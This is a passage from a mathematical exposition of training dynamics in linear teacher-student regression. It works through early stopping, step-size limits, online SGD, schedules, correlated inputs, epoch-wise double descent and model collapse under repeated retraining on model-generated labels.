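at long times. Training for a hundred times as long reduces the error only tenfold, even though the examples are just sufficient to determine the teacher. With noise, the second term of E(t) grows roughly as 0.66σ²√t, so the error never settles.

### Steps of finite size

With a finite step size η, each step multiplies the unlearned part of a direction by 1 − ηa, so (1 − ηa)ᵏ replaces exp(−at) after k steps. This shrinks only if ηa is below 2. Bos and Opper therefore find that the step size must be less than twice the inverse of the largest eigenvalue:

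η < 2/(1 + √α)².

The largest stable step size is 0.5 at α = 1 and 0.34 at α = 2. The largest eigenvalue sets this limit, and the smallest determines how many steps are needed. Even with a step size close to the limit, the unlearned part along the slowest direction takes about 17 steps to shrink by a factor of e at α = 2, and about 720 at α = 0.9.

Bös and Opper also counted the training steps in simulations with 200 inputs. The number of steps diverged near α = 1 when they trained until the training error was close to its minimum, but increased only slightly there when they stopped as soon as the test error began to rise.

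With many more examples than inputs, they found that two steps are enough to reach the best possible rate of convergence, provided the step size is the inverse of the largest eigenvalue. This works because all the eigenvalues are then close to α, so one step of about 1/α nearly solves the problem. The unlearned signal contributes about 5/α to the error after one step and 42/α² after two, while the noise term is σ²/α. For σ² = 0.25, however, the 42/α² term falls below the noise term only when α exceeds 168.

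Momentum speeds up the slow directions by adding a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, show that a direction with a small enough eigenvalue then behaves as if the step size were η/(1 − β). The stability limit also rises by a factor of 1 + β. At α = 0.9, momentum with β = 0.9 reduces the 720 steps to about 60.

### Directions the student never learns

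When α is below 1, the weights along directions with a zero eigenvalue keep their initial values throughout training. Advani and colleagues call these directions a frozen subspace.

Suppose the student starts from random weights with variance s² instead of from zero. These weights are unrelated to the teacher, so on average they leave R unchanged, but they add s² times the average of exp(−2at) to both Q and E. This extra error decays to zero for α above 1, but (1 − α)s² of it remains for α below 1. At α = 0.5, σ² = 0.25 and s = 1, this remainder raises the final error from 0.75 to 1.25, which is worse than always outputting zero.

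With early stopping, large initial weights increase the error even when no direction is frozen, because training ends before their contribution has fully decayed. At α = 1 and σ² = 0.25, starting with s = 1 raises the lowest error from 0.400 to 0.609 and delays it from t = 2.5 to about 4.9. Advani and colleagues conclude that early stopping works well only with small initial weights. A ridge penalty also helps, because it makes the weights decay in every direction, including the frozen ones.

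Krogh and Hertz describe a related problem that arises when random noise disturbs the weights during training. Nothing pulls the weights back in the frozen directions, so they perform a random walk there, and for α below 1 the test error grows in proportion to the training time.

### The best time to stop

Let u be the fraction of a direction that the student has learned. The error along that direction is

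(1 − u)² + σ²u²/a,

which is smallest at u = a/(a + σ²). Setting 1 − exp(−at) equal to this gives the best stopping time for the direction:

t = (1/a) ln(1 + a/σ²).

At σ² = 0.25, the best stopping time for a direction with eigenvalue a is 0.71 for a = 4, 1.61 for a = 1 and 3.4 for a = 0.1, and it approaches 1/σ² = 4 as a goes to zero. At α = 1 the eigenvalues run from 0 to 4, so any single stopping time is too late for some directions and too early for others. The best single time is 2.5. For a given eigenvalue, the best stopping time grows only logarithmically with 1/σ² as the noise decreases.

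In ridge regression, a single penalty, λ = σ², gives the best fraction for every a. This is why the penalised student has the lower error in every row of the table, although the difference is at most 4%. Advani and colleagues measured the error against noisy labels and likewise found a gap of at most 3% at σ² = 0.2.

One can also combine gradient descent with a penalty. The learned fraction at time t is then

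[a/(a + λ)] × [1 − exp(−(a + λ)t)].

Along a direction with eigenvalue a, the fraction of the least-squares solution that the student has learned rises steadily towards a/(a + λ). If λ is at least σ², this fraction never passes its best value, a/(a + σ²), so the error along each direction only falls. A student with λ = σ² therefore cannot overfit by training for too long. The penalty also keeps the relaxation time to at most 1/λ, which is 4 for λ = 0.25, even at α = 1.

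### Does stopping at time t act like a penalty of 1/t?

A common rule of thumb equates gradient descent stopped at time t with ridge regression at λ = 1/t. Gradient descent learns a fraction 1 − exp(−at), and ridge regression learns at/(1 + at). Both fractions are close to at when at is small, and both approach 1 when it is large. In between, gradient descent learns more. For example, when at = 1, it learns 0.63 and ridge regression learns 0.50.

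Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) turn this comparison into a bound in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. Gradient descent never leaves a larger fraction unlearned than ridge does, so its error from missing signal is no larger either. It learns at most 1.2985 times the fraction that ridge learns, so its error from noise is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as large. So for uncorrelated inputs, the early-stopped student's test error, averaged over the label noise, is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge student with λ = 1/t. This holds at every t, for any training inputs and any teacher, without a high-dimensional limit. If one tunes t and λ separately and averages over teachers, the factor falls to 1.22.

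In practice, the two methods' errors are closer than the bounds suggest. Ali and colleagues simulated 500 examples with 1,000 inputs and σ² = 1. The ratio of the errors was at most 1.22 at any t, and the ratio of the two lowest errors was 1.004. When they compared students with equally long weight vectors instead, the errors never differed by more than 0.5%. They don't explain this agreement, but it suggests that matching the two methods by Q works better than using the rule λ = 1/t.

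The rule is least reliable for choosing when to stop. The best penalty, 0.25, corresponds to t = 4, but the best times in the table are all between 2 and 2.5. At α = 1, stopping at t = 4 gives an error of 0.415 instead of 0.400.

An exact version of the rule needs a different penalty for each direction. Ali and colleagues show that gradient descent at time t solves a ridge problem with a penalty of a/(exp(at) − 1) along each direction. This is close to 1/t for small a and much smaller for large a. Pezeshki and colleagues use 1/t for every direction, which lets them calculate R(t) and Q(t) with the replica method. The approximation understates overfitting. For α = 1, σ² = 0.25 and t = 10, it gives E = 0.44 instead of the exact 0.53.

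### One pass over fresh examples

In one-pass stochastic gradient descent, the student updates its weights after each example and never sees that example again:

w → w + ηδx, where δ = y − w·x

is its error on the new label before the update. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, analysed this kind of training for two-layer networks. The linear case is much shorter.

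Taking the dot product of the new weights with w* shows that the update changes R by

ηδy*/d.

Squaring the new weights shows that it changes Q by

(2ηδŷ + η²δ²‖x‖²)/d,

where ‖x‖² is close to 1. Since the student has not seen x before, the averages over the new example are the familiar ones. The average of δy* is 1 − R, that of δŷ is R − Q, and that of δ² is E + σ². Let τ be the number of examples so far divided by d, so that each update advances τ by 1/d. For large d, the random parts of the updates average out and leave

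dR/dτ = η(1 − R),

dQ/dτ = 2η(R − Q) + η²(1 + σ² + Q − 2R).

*Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (2026) points out that the η² term, which one would usually drop for small steps, has to stay because it is of the same order in 1/d as the linear term. The η² term accounts for the length that each update adds in a nearly random direction.

Combining the two equations gives one for the test error alone:

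dE/dτ = −η(2 − η)E + η²σ².

Starting from zero weights, the error moves exponentially from 1 to its final value

E = ησ²/(2 − η),

and R(τ) = 1 − exp(−ητ). For σ² = 0.25 the results are as follows.

| Step size η | Final E | Rate of approach η(2 − η) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.750 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 4.750 | 0.19 |

The error stays above zero however many examples the student sees, because every update fits some of the noise in the latest label. At η = 1, the student fits each new label exactly, including its noise. Larger steps overshoot the label, so the error approaches its final value more slowly than at η = 1, and that final value is higher. Training with η = 1.5 is no faster than with η = 0.5 and ends with nine times the error.

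Advani and Saxe (2017), in an earlier version of the 2020 paper, note that overtraining is impossible in one-pass learning, since each fresh example gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Likewise, under the equation for E with a fixed step, the error never falls and then rises again, but it can rise from the start if η is too large. For σ² = 0.25 this happens above η = 1.6, where the final error exceeds 1.

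### The instability at η = 2

After an update, the student's error on the example it has just seen is (1 − η)δ. If η is above 2, this is larger in magnitude than the error before the update, so each example pushes the student further from the teacher and E grows without limit. Q also diverges, but R still approaches 1, as it does for any positive η, because the errors in the weights average out over training sets.

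Valeyre (2026), in *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, solves the same problem exactly at finite size. For Gaussian inputs, the results translate into a critical step of 2d/(d + 2) and a final error of

ησ²/[2 − η(1 + 2/d)].

For Gaussian inputs, the critical step is 1.67 at d = 10 and 1.96 at d = 100. For inputs with entries ±1/√d it is exactly 2, because every input vector has length 1. Gaussian input vectors vary in length, and the long ones cause larger overshoots.

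If each update averages the gradient over a batch of B fresh examples, Valeyre's critical step becomes 2dB/(d + B + 1). It grows in proportion to B for small batches and levels off once B exceeds d.

When the student uses one example at a time, with fixed β and large d, momentum is only another way to set the step size, so it does not help in the same way. Each example contributes its update, then β times that update, then β² times, and so on, which adds up to a step of η/(1 − β). Nearly all of that sum is applied long before the student has seen another d examples. Wang and colleagues similarly find that, for inputs whose strengths follow a power law, momentum at small batch sizes does not change how quickly the error falls with the amount of data. It helps at large batch sizes, where it allows a longer effective step than plain gradient descent can take without becoming unstable.

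### Changing the step during training

A large step learns quickly and a small one leaves less noise, so it makes sense to start large and finish small. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* treats the choice of schedule as a control problem, in which the order-parameter equations are the system to steer. For the linear student, the solution is simple. Since E obeys an equation of its own, and a lower error now can never lead to a higher one later under the same schedule, the best step is always the one that reduces E fastest:

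η = E/(E + σ²).

This starts at 0.8 for σ² = 0.25 and later falls roughly as 1/τ. Substituting it into the equation for E and integrating gives

τ = σ²(1/E − 1) + ln(1/E).

After 2d examples the error is 0.268, only slightly lower than the 0.272 reached with the best constant step. The difference is larger after 20d examples, when the error is 0.016, compared with 0.024 for the best constant step.

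This schedule doesn't depend on how long training will last, but this holds only for inputs of equal strength. *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) derives the best schedules for inputs with power-law strengths. The planned length of training matters there because weak directions need large steps for a long time, while the noise these steps leave in strong directions can be removed quickly near the end. For easier tasks, the best step size decreases gradually to zero. For harder ones, it stays at its maximum for most of training and then drops over a final stretch, which takes up a smaller share of longer runs.

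### Repeated passes

In practice, a student often goes through the same examples many times, one at a time and with steps of finite size. R and Q are then no longer enough. The weights already depend on the examples that the student sees again, so the changes in R and Q involve new overlaps such as w*·XᵀXw/d, whose changes involve further ones, and so on without end. Sollich and Barber, in *Online learning from finite training sets*, solve this by following a whole function that contains all these overlaps. For students that draw examples at random from a fixed set without a penalty, they find that the final error at large α is

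E ≈ σ²[1/α + η/(2 − η)].

The first term comes from the limited data and the second from the step size, as in the one-pass formula. For σ² = 0.25, α = 20 and η = 0.1, the two are nearly equal, at 0.0125 and 0.0132. When α is below 1, the step size has no effect on the final error, because the student's weights stop changing once it fits every label exactly. Simulations with only 50 inputs agree with the theory. With the step size tuned to the available training time, updating after every example is almost as good as using the whole data set for each step.

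Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *SGD in the Large*, showed that for large problems the error in this scheme follows a deterministic equation in which the current error depends on all earlier ones. Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, extended the exact treatment to nonlinear models. The dynamics approach those of gradient descent with very small steps as the step size shrinks, and those described by the one-pass equations as the data set grows.

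To measure the benefit of repeating data, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) defines an effective reuse rate, which is the number of fresh examples a single pass needs to match several passes over a data set, divided by the size of that data set. We can compute a similar ratio here by comparing early-stopped gradient descent with a single pass on the best schedule. For σ² = 0.25, the ratio is 1.15 at α = 0.5, 1.29 at α = 1 and 1.41 at α = 2. The ridge student with λ = σ² sets an upper limit, since no method has a lower test error on average over Gaussian teachers. At α = 2 the limit is 1.46, so no number of passes over 2d examples can do better than a single pass over about 2.9d fresh ones.

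## Inputs whose directions differ in strength

In the calculations so far, new inputs vary equally in every direction, but real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others. For example, neighbouring pixels of an image tend to brighten and darken together, so images differ a lot in overall brightness and only a little in fine detail. R and Q still determine the test error for such inputs, but they now depend on how much of the teacher's output comes from the directions in which the inputs vary most.

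### R and Q for correlated inputs

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, whose entries are the averages of xᵢxⱼ. Scale the teacher so that its output again has variance 1, which means w*ᵀΣw* = 1. The averages of y*ŷ and ŷ² are then

R = w*ᵀΣw and Q = wᵀΣw,

and expanding the square gives E = 1 + Q − 2R as before. Uncorrelated inputs have Σ = I/d, which brings back the plain dot products.

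Each eigenvector of Σ is a direction in input space, and its eigenvalue sᵢ is the direction's strength, meaning the variance of the inputs along it. The direction contributes a share cᵢ = sᵢw*ᵢ² of the variance of the teacher's output, where w*ᵢ is the teacher's weight along that direction. These shares add up to 1.

### The effective penalty

For uncorrelated inputs, we could treat each eigenvector of XᵀX separately. That no longer works for Q, because XᵀX and Σ have different eigenvectors. Sollich's method of adding one example at a time still works, though, and it leads to a simple rule. In the high-dimensional limit, the ridge student learns on average a fraction

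sᵢ/(sᵢ + τ)

of the teacher's weight along direction i. The number τ is the effective penalty. It solves

n = Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + τ) + λ/τ.

To derive this, write M = XᵀX + λI as before, and let G be the average of xᵀM⁻¹x over new inputs. For uncorrelated inputs, G is the response function g. For a training example, xᵀM⁻¹x is G/(1 + G) instead, so the sum over all n examples is nG/(1 + G). This sum is also the trace of XᵀXM⁻¹, which is the total of the learned fractions. For large d, XᵀX can be replaced inside the inverse by nΣ/(1 + G), which gives the fractions above with τ = λ(1 + G)/n. Writing n as nG/(1 + G) + n/(1 + G) then gives the two terms of the equation.

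The equation divides the n examples between the directions and the ridge penalty. A fully learned direction accounts for one example, and the ridge penalty accounts for whatever the directions do not. The student learns directions much stronger than τ almost completely and almost ignores those much weaker than τ. If n is smaller than d, there are too few examples to learn every direction fully, so τ stays positive even when λ is zero.

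The learned fractions give R directly:

R = Σᵢ cᵢsᵢ/(sᵢ + τ).

The test error needs two more sums. Let B = Σᵢ cᵢ[τ/(sᵢ + τ)]², the error from the signal that the average student misses, and let γ = (1/n) Σᵢ [sᵢ/(sᵢ + τ)]². Then

E = B + γ(E + σ²), or E = (B + γσ²)/(1 − γ).

The term γ(E + σ²) is the variance between training sets. E appears on both sides because each example disturbs the student in proportion to the student's error on its label, and that error includes both the unlearned part of the rule and the noise. Q then follows as Q = E − 1 + 2R. *Gradient flow in the gaussian covariate model* (Bodin and Macris, 2022) derives equivalent formulas in a more general setting, and its ζ equals nτ here.

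When every direction has strength sᵢ = 1/d and there is no ridge penalty, the budget equation becomes α = 1/(1 + dτ) for α below 1. Then R = α, B = (1 − α)² and γ = α, so E = 1 − α + σ²α/(1 − α), as before. For α above 1, τ and B go to zero and γ = 1/α, so E = σ²/(α − 1).

### Strong directions help only if the teacher uses them

Suppose half the directions have strength 1.8/d and the other half 0.2/d, with α = 0.5 and no penalty. The solution is dτ = 0.6, and the student learns 75% of the teacher's weight along each strong direction and 25% along each weak one. If all strengths were equal, it would learn 50% along every direction. The results for σ² = 0.25 depend on where the teacher's variance lies.

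| Share of the teacher's variance in the strong half | R | Q | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.70 | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 1.38 | 1.78 |
| Equal strengths, any teacher | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The teacher in the 90% row has weights of similar size in every direction, and is slightly easier to learn than it would be if all input directions had equal strength. A teacher that relies on the weak directions is much harder to learn. Even without label noise, the student in the 10% row would have an error of 1.37, worse than a student that always outputs zero. The signal that the 10% student fails to learn disturbs its weights along the strong directions, just as noise would.

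A large group of very weak directions also acts like an additional ridge penalty equal to the sum of their strengths. This is because a direction with sᵢ much smaller than τ contributes about sᵢ/τ to the budget, which has the same form as the penalty term λ/τ. Any signal in these directions acts like additional label noise.

Strengths that fall gradually can remove the double descent peak. Suppose they fall as 1/i², there are far more directions than examples, and λ is zero. Replacing the sums by integrals, the student learns more than half of the teacher's weight along roughly the first 0.64n directions. In this case γ = ½, so

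E = 2B + σ².

With more data, the student learns more directions and B falls, but the noise still adds σ² to the error as long as d is much larger than n. If all directions have equal strength, the noise term is instead small when n is far below d and diverges as n approaches d.

### When the student sees different features

The teacher may also use features that the student doesn't have. Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021) describe this case with the Gaussian covariate model in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*. Each example consists of two correlated Gaussian vectors, u for the teacher and v for the student, which can have different dimensions. Three matrices specify the problem: the covariance of u, the covariance of v, and the covariance between the two. If u and v are the same, this is the ordinary teacher-student model.

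Three numbers now determine the test error for squared loss:

E = ρ + q − 2m.

Here ρ is the variance of the teacher's output, q (our Q) is the student's squared length measured with the covariance of v, and m (our R) is the average product of the teacher's and student's outputs. Scaling the teacher's output so that ρ = 1 gives the familiar formula. Loureiro and colleagues keep ρ separate because the teacher can be any function of a weighted sum or come from data with its own scale.

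To see what missing features do, split the teacher's output into the best linear prediction from v and a remainder with variance ℓ. For Gaussian features, the remainder is independent of v, so it acts as extra label noise and also adds ℓ to the error directly. If it has d uncorrelated features and more than d examples, its unpenalised error is

E = ℓ + (σ² + ℓ)/(α − 1).

Without label noise, this is the earlier formula for a nonlinear teacher, with ℓ in place of G − H².

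Bodin and Macris represent label noise without a separate noise term. They give the teacher extra features that the student does not see, and let the number of these features grow with d. In the uncorrelated case, their final error for α > 1 is σ²α/(α − 1). This equals E + σ² because the hidden features also contribute to new labels.

Loureiro and colleagues derived their equations with the replica method and proved them for convex losses and penalties using Gaussian comparison inequalities. They also ran simulations in which the strength of direction i falls as 1/i², using ridge regression with a vanishing penalty and a linear teacher. The results, averaged over 10 runs, matched the theory.

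For ridge regression, they find that the error on new labels is (1 + V)² times the training error, where V is the quantity called G above. This extends the leave-one-out formula to correlated inputs. Bodin and Macris derive the same ratio for a student that has finished training, and note that it does not hold partway through training.

### A model with two learning speeds

Differences in strength can also cause double descent over training time, because the student may overfit the strong directions before it learns the weak ones. Pezeshki and colleagues built a model with two groups of features to study this effect.

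The teacher computes y* = w*·z from d uncorrelated inputs z, each of variance 1/d. The student receives x = Fᵀz instead, where F is a fixed d × d matrix with p singular values equal to σ₁ and d − p equal to a smaller number σ₂. We can take F to be diagonal, so that it multiplies the first p inputs by σ₁ and the others by σ₂. The ratio κ = σ₁/σ₂ is the condition number of F.

No information is lost, since the student could match the teacher by dividing each teacher weight by the corresponding singular value. But gradient descent is much slower along the weak inputs. Multiplying an input by σ₂ multiplies both its contribution to the gradient and the effect of any change in its weight on the output by σ₂. Learning is therefore about κ² times slower along the weak inputs than along the strong ones, or 10,000 times slower for κ = 100.

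R and Q are easiest to compute from the weights Fw, which act on the original inputs z:

R = w*·Fw/d and Q = ‖Fw‖²/d.

Pezeshki and colleagues simulated the model with d = 100, p = 70 and n = 150, and averaged over 100 random seeds. They compared three values of the condition number κ, and the results closely matched their formulas. A second descent appeared at κ = 100.

### Following the two stages

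When κ is large, the fast group finishes training before the slow group has changed much, so the uncorrelated results can be used to work out the path. The calculation uses the sizes from the simulation, with σ² = 0.25, σ₁ = 1 and zero initial weights.

During the first stage, only the 70 fast inputs matter. They carry 0.7 of the teacher's variance. The other 0.3 comes from slow inputs that the student has hardly begun to use, so it acts as noise, and the total noise variance is 0.55. The test error falls to 0.55 and then rises as the fast weights fit this noise. When they have finished, the error is

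E = 0.3 + 0.55 × 70/(150 − 70) = 0.78.

In the second stage, the slow weights begin to grow. The fast weights adjust quickly, and at each moment they are the least-squares fit to whatever part of the labels the slow weights do not explain. Let e be the error in the slow part of the student's output. To the fast weights this error is noise of variance e, on top of the label noise, so the total test error is

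E = e + (e + σ²)p/(n − p).

As the student learns the slow inputs, e falls from its initial value of 0.3. This lowers E directly and removes noise from the fast weights. For the sizes used here, each reduction of 0.1 in e lowers E by 0.19.

The slow group has fewer examples to learn from than the fast group. Fitting the 70 fast weights uses 70 of the 150 independent combinations of labels, which leaves 80 for the 30 slow weights. The slow weights eventually overfit too, and e rises from a minimum of 0.09 to a final value of 0.15.

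| Stage of training | R | Q | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| First minimum | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Fast group finished | 0.70 | 1.18 | 0.78 |
| Second minimum | 0.92 | 1.23 | 0.39 |
| End of training | 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

In the R-Q plane, with R again on the horizontal axis, the path runs up and to the right until the first minimum, then turns steeply upwards. On this steep stretch R rises by 0.22, which would lower the error by 0.44, but Q rises by 0.67, so the error rises. The path then runs almost level to the right while the student learns the slow inputs. R rises by another 0.22 and Q by only 0.05, so the error falls by half. Finally, the path turns upwards again as the slow weights fit noise.

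Pezeshki and colleagues draw the same kind of path for several condition numbers κ. For κ = 100,000, the slow inputs take so long to learn that the path effectively stops where the student has learned the fast group, and the student appears to overfit in the ordinary way. For smaller κ, the path continues towards the end point on the right.

This double descent occurs even without label noise. With σ² = 0 and the same sizes, the error falls to 0.47, rises to 0.56 and then falls to zero, because the slow signal not yet learned is enough to make the fast group overfit. Label noise does affect whether long training is worthwhile. The final error is σ²d/(n − d), which is below the error at the end of the first stage only if σ² is less than n/d − 1, or 0.5 here. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the groups.

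A ridge penalty can remove the second descent. To match the teacher at κ = 100, the slow weights must be 100 times as large as the fast ones, so they add 10,000 times as much to the penalty term. By the budget equation, a penalty of only 0.000065 stops the student from learning more than half of the slow signal. Pezeshki and colleagues likewise found the usual fall and rise in error at intermediate penalties, and double descent at small ones. No single penalty is best for both groups of weights; at σ² = 0.25, the best values are 0.25 for the fast weights and 0.000025 for the slow ones. Using both gives E = 0.25, half the final error without a penalty.

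The two-stage calculation requires a large κ. When the speeds are closer together, the stages overlap and the calculation must follow all the directions at once. Bodin and Macris solve this problem in the high-dimensional limit for gradient descent with very small steps. In their solution, R(t) requires a single integral and Q(t) a double integral, because Q involves pairs of eigenvectors of XᵀX that the covariance matrix couples. They also show that a suitable choice of strengths can produce any number of descents.

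### Other explanations of the second descent

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, had already traced double descent over training time to features of different strength. They study linear regression with many more examples than inputs, where XᵀX is nearly diagonal and the student learns each feature almost independently. The error is then close to a sum of U-shaped curves, one per feature. Each curve falls as the student learns the feature's signal and rises as it fits noise, and the curves for strong features reach their minimum earlier. In their example, two features contribute equally to the teacher's variance but have standard deviations of 1 and 0.15, so the student learns one about 44 times as fast as the other, and the sum of the two curves falls, rises and falls again.

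The sum of separate curves leaves out the effect of one feature's unlearned signal on another's weights. In the model of Pezeshki and colleagues, that effect accounts for more than half of the noise that the fast group fits at σ² = 0.25. It shrinks in proportion to d/n, but so does the contribution of label noise. The error bound in Heckel and Yilmaz's theorem contains a term of the same order, so the theorem does not rule out the effect. The sum is therefore a good guide to when each feature overfits, but it can underestimate how much each one does.

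As a remedy, Heckel and Yilmaz propose choosing a separate step size for each feature so that all the curves reach their minimum at the same time. In the two-speed model, multiplying the step size of the slow weights by κ² makes training identical to training on uncorrelated inputs. With the sizes and noise used above, the error then has a single minimum of 0.26, compared with 0.39 at the lower of the two minima before. So the second descent arises partly because the step sizes are poorly matched to the inputs.

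Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, get a second descent from inputs whose directions all have equal strength. The eigenvalues of XᵀX still differ by chance in a finite training set, and they add noise only along directions whose eigenvalue is above the mean. The student first learns and overfits these directions, then learns the noise-free directions with small eigenvalues. At α = 1 the final error in their model is 0.22σ², whereas ordinary label noise would make it infinite.

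In this model, double descent occurs only when n is close to d and the noise exceeds a threshold. Above a second, higher threshold, the second minimum is no better than the first, so early stopping gives the lowest error. Between the two thresholds, a rule that stops training as soon as the error rises would stop at the first minimum, even though the second is lower.

These conditions depend on how the model distributes the noise. In the two-speed model, double descent occurs at n = 1.5d and without any label noise. Stephenson and Lee's model also places the noise less naturally. Independent label errors would affect all directions equally, so their noise has to be correlated across examples. Their model is best seen as showing that the second descent requires slow directions that are cleaner than the fast ones. The two-speed model meets this requirement differently, because most of the signal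 that disturbed the fast group is already explained by the time the student learns the slow inputs.

Depth may add further causes of epoch-wise double descent. Heckel and Yilmaz find that each layer of a small two-layer network can produce a U-shaped error curve, and *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks* (2024) identifies a possible factor that is absent from one-layer models.

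### Testing the shortcut formulas

Pezeshki and colleagues give two sets of formulas for R(t) and Q(t). The first is exact, but requires the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of XᵀX for a particular training set. The second, equations 13 to 15 of their 2021 preprint, is a shortcut that needs only n, d, p, the two singular values and the training time. It applies the replica solution for uncorrelated inputs to each group separately, using the rule λ = 1/t.

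The following check of the shortcut is a new, unpublished calculation. With F = I, there is only one group, which we split artificially into two halves of size p = d/2. With n = d/4 examples and long training, the exact overlap is R = α = 0.25. In the shortcut, each half has d/2 inputs and d/4 examples, so the student learns half of that part of the teacher. Each half contributes 0.25, which gives R = 0.5, twice the correct value.

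The mistake is that both groups have the full set of examples to themselves. In terms of the effective penalty, the shortcut solves a separate budget equation for each group, with n examples in both. The correct equation has a single budget and a single τ:

n = pf₁ + (d − p)f₂ + λ/τ,

where f₁ and f₂ are the fractions learned in the two groups. With n = d/4 the shortcut spends d/4 examples on each half, or d/2 in total.

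The values of Q fail as well. In this example, the shortcut's equations for the two parts of Q reduce to

Q₁ = Q₂ + 0.25 + σ² and Q₂ = Q₁ + 0.25 + σ²,

which contradict each other. As n approaches d/4, the solution diverges. The shortcut therefore puts a double descent peak at n = d/4, although the true peak is at n = d and the exact Q here is only 0.25 + σ²/3.

When n is larger than d, there are enough examples for both groups, and counting them twice causes no error in the long run. The shortcut gives R₁ = p/d and R₂ = (d − p)/d, which correctly add up to 1. Its equations for Q have the solution Q = 1 + σ²d/(n − d), which is also correct. The published simulation, with n = 150 and d = 100, satisfies this condition.

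Partway through training, the shortcut is still only approximate. With F = I, a penalty of 0.5 and the simulation's sizes, it gives R = 0.69, while the exact ridge value is 0.63. At κ = 100 it describes the first stage correctly, apart from the error from replacing training time with a penalty. In the second stage it counts 150 examples for the slow group instead of the remaining 80, so it predicts the start of the second descent too early by a factor of about 1.9. This error is easy to miss when the two descents are separated by a factor of about 10,000 in time, which may be why the formulas and the simulation appeared to agree.

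This check applies to the 2021 preprint. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022 has a reworded abstract, and its formulas may differ from those tested here. The error doesn't affect the explanation of double descent, which follows from the exact dynamics. But calculations with fewer examples than inputs should use the single budget equation instead of the shortcut.

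## Students trained on another model's labels

In practice, the labels often come from another trained model, as when one language model trains on text that an earlier one wrote. Here, "labeller" means that other model, and "teacher" still means the true rule w*. The student trains only on the labeller's outputs, but its test error is still measured against the teacher. Repeated training on such labels can destroy what the first student learned, but a student sometimes ends up closer to the teacher than its labeller is.

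### The overlaps among three models

Let b be the labeller's weights, and let the inputs be uncorrelated. Since the teacher's length is fixed, five overlaps describe the three models:

- R_b = w*·b/d and Q_b = b·b/d for the labeller,
- the usual R and Q for the student,
- C = b·w/d between the labeller and the student.

The student's test error is E = 1 + Q − 2R as before, and the labeller's is E_b = 1 + Q_b − 2R_b. C affects only the mean squared disagreement between student and labeller, Q_b + Q − 2C, which is all one can measure without correct labels. In *Analysis of on-line learning*, Miyoshi and Okada derive the same three expressions, apart from a factor of ½ and noise on the outputs.

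C does affect the error if one averages the two models' predictions. The error of the mixture cb + (1 − c)w contains the term 2c(1 − c)(1 − R_b − R + C), which is small when the two models make unrelated mistakes. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) estimates the correlation between these mistakes from a small set of correctly labelled examples and uses it to choose c without retraining either model.

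To find R and Q, suppose the student fits fresh inputs with labels b·x + ε, using a ridge penalty λ. The ridge solution then holds with b in place of w*. The fresh inputs are independent of both w* and b, so averaging over directions gives

R = (1 − λg)R_b,

Q = (1 − 2λg − λ²g′)Q_b + σ²(g + λg′),

C = (1 − λg)Q_b.

If the labeller is the teacher itself, R_b = Q_b = 1 and the first two formulas are the usual ridge ones.

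### Repeated retraining

Each student now labels the data for the next. Generation 1 trains on the teacher's noisy labels. Every later generation trains without a penalty on n fresh inputs, whose labels are the previous student's predictions plus new noise of variance σ².

For α above 1, a student would copy its labeller exactly if the labels had no noise. With noise, R stays at 1 and each generation adds σ²/(α − 1) to Q, so after k generations

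E = kσ²/(α − 1).

For α below 1, the student keeps only the part of its labeller that lies in the n directions its inputs span. This multiplies R by α each time, so R = αᵏ, and the squared length follows

Q(k+1) = αQ(k) + σ²α/(1 − α).

Starting from the teacher's squared length of 1, the solution gives

E = (1 − αᵏ)[1 + σ²α/(1 − α)²].

The table shows both cases for σ² = 0.25.

| Generation | Q, α = 2 | E, α = 2 | R, α = 0.5 | Q, α = 0.5 | E, α = 0.5 |
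|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 1.3125 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.0625 | 0.531 | 1.406 |
| Limit | infinite | infinite | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

At α = 0.5, the second generation is already worse than a student that always outputs zero. At α = 2, this first happens in the fifth generation. The errors at α = 0.5 level off at 1.5, but by then the student's weights contain only accumulated noise and no information about the teacher.

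### Published analyses of model collapse

Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, derived both results in regression. For α above 1, they found the same linear growth in error. For α below 1 without label noise, they found that the squared length shrinks as αᵏ, which agrees with the recursion for Q at σ² = 0. They also compared the student with one that always outputs zero. In the notation used here, the student becomes worse after about (α − 1)/σ² generations. (Their printed condition divides by α − 1 instead of multiplying, which contradicts the formula just above it.)

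For α below 1, the error depends on whether each generation gets new inputs. If all generations share the same inputs, only the first generation loses part of the teacher, so R stays at α. But the noise adds up in the same n directions, and the error at generation k is 1 − α + kσ²α/(1 − α). At α = 0.5, this gives 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 for the first four generations. The error is lower than with fresh inputs for generations 2 and 3, and higher from generation 4 on.

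A ridge penalty in the last generation helps, but the usual choice λ = σ² is too small. Suppose the labeller has R_b = 1 and error v. The last student's error along a direction with eigenvalue a is then

(λ² + σ²a + va²)/(a + λ)²,

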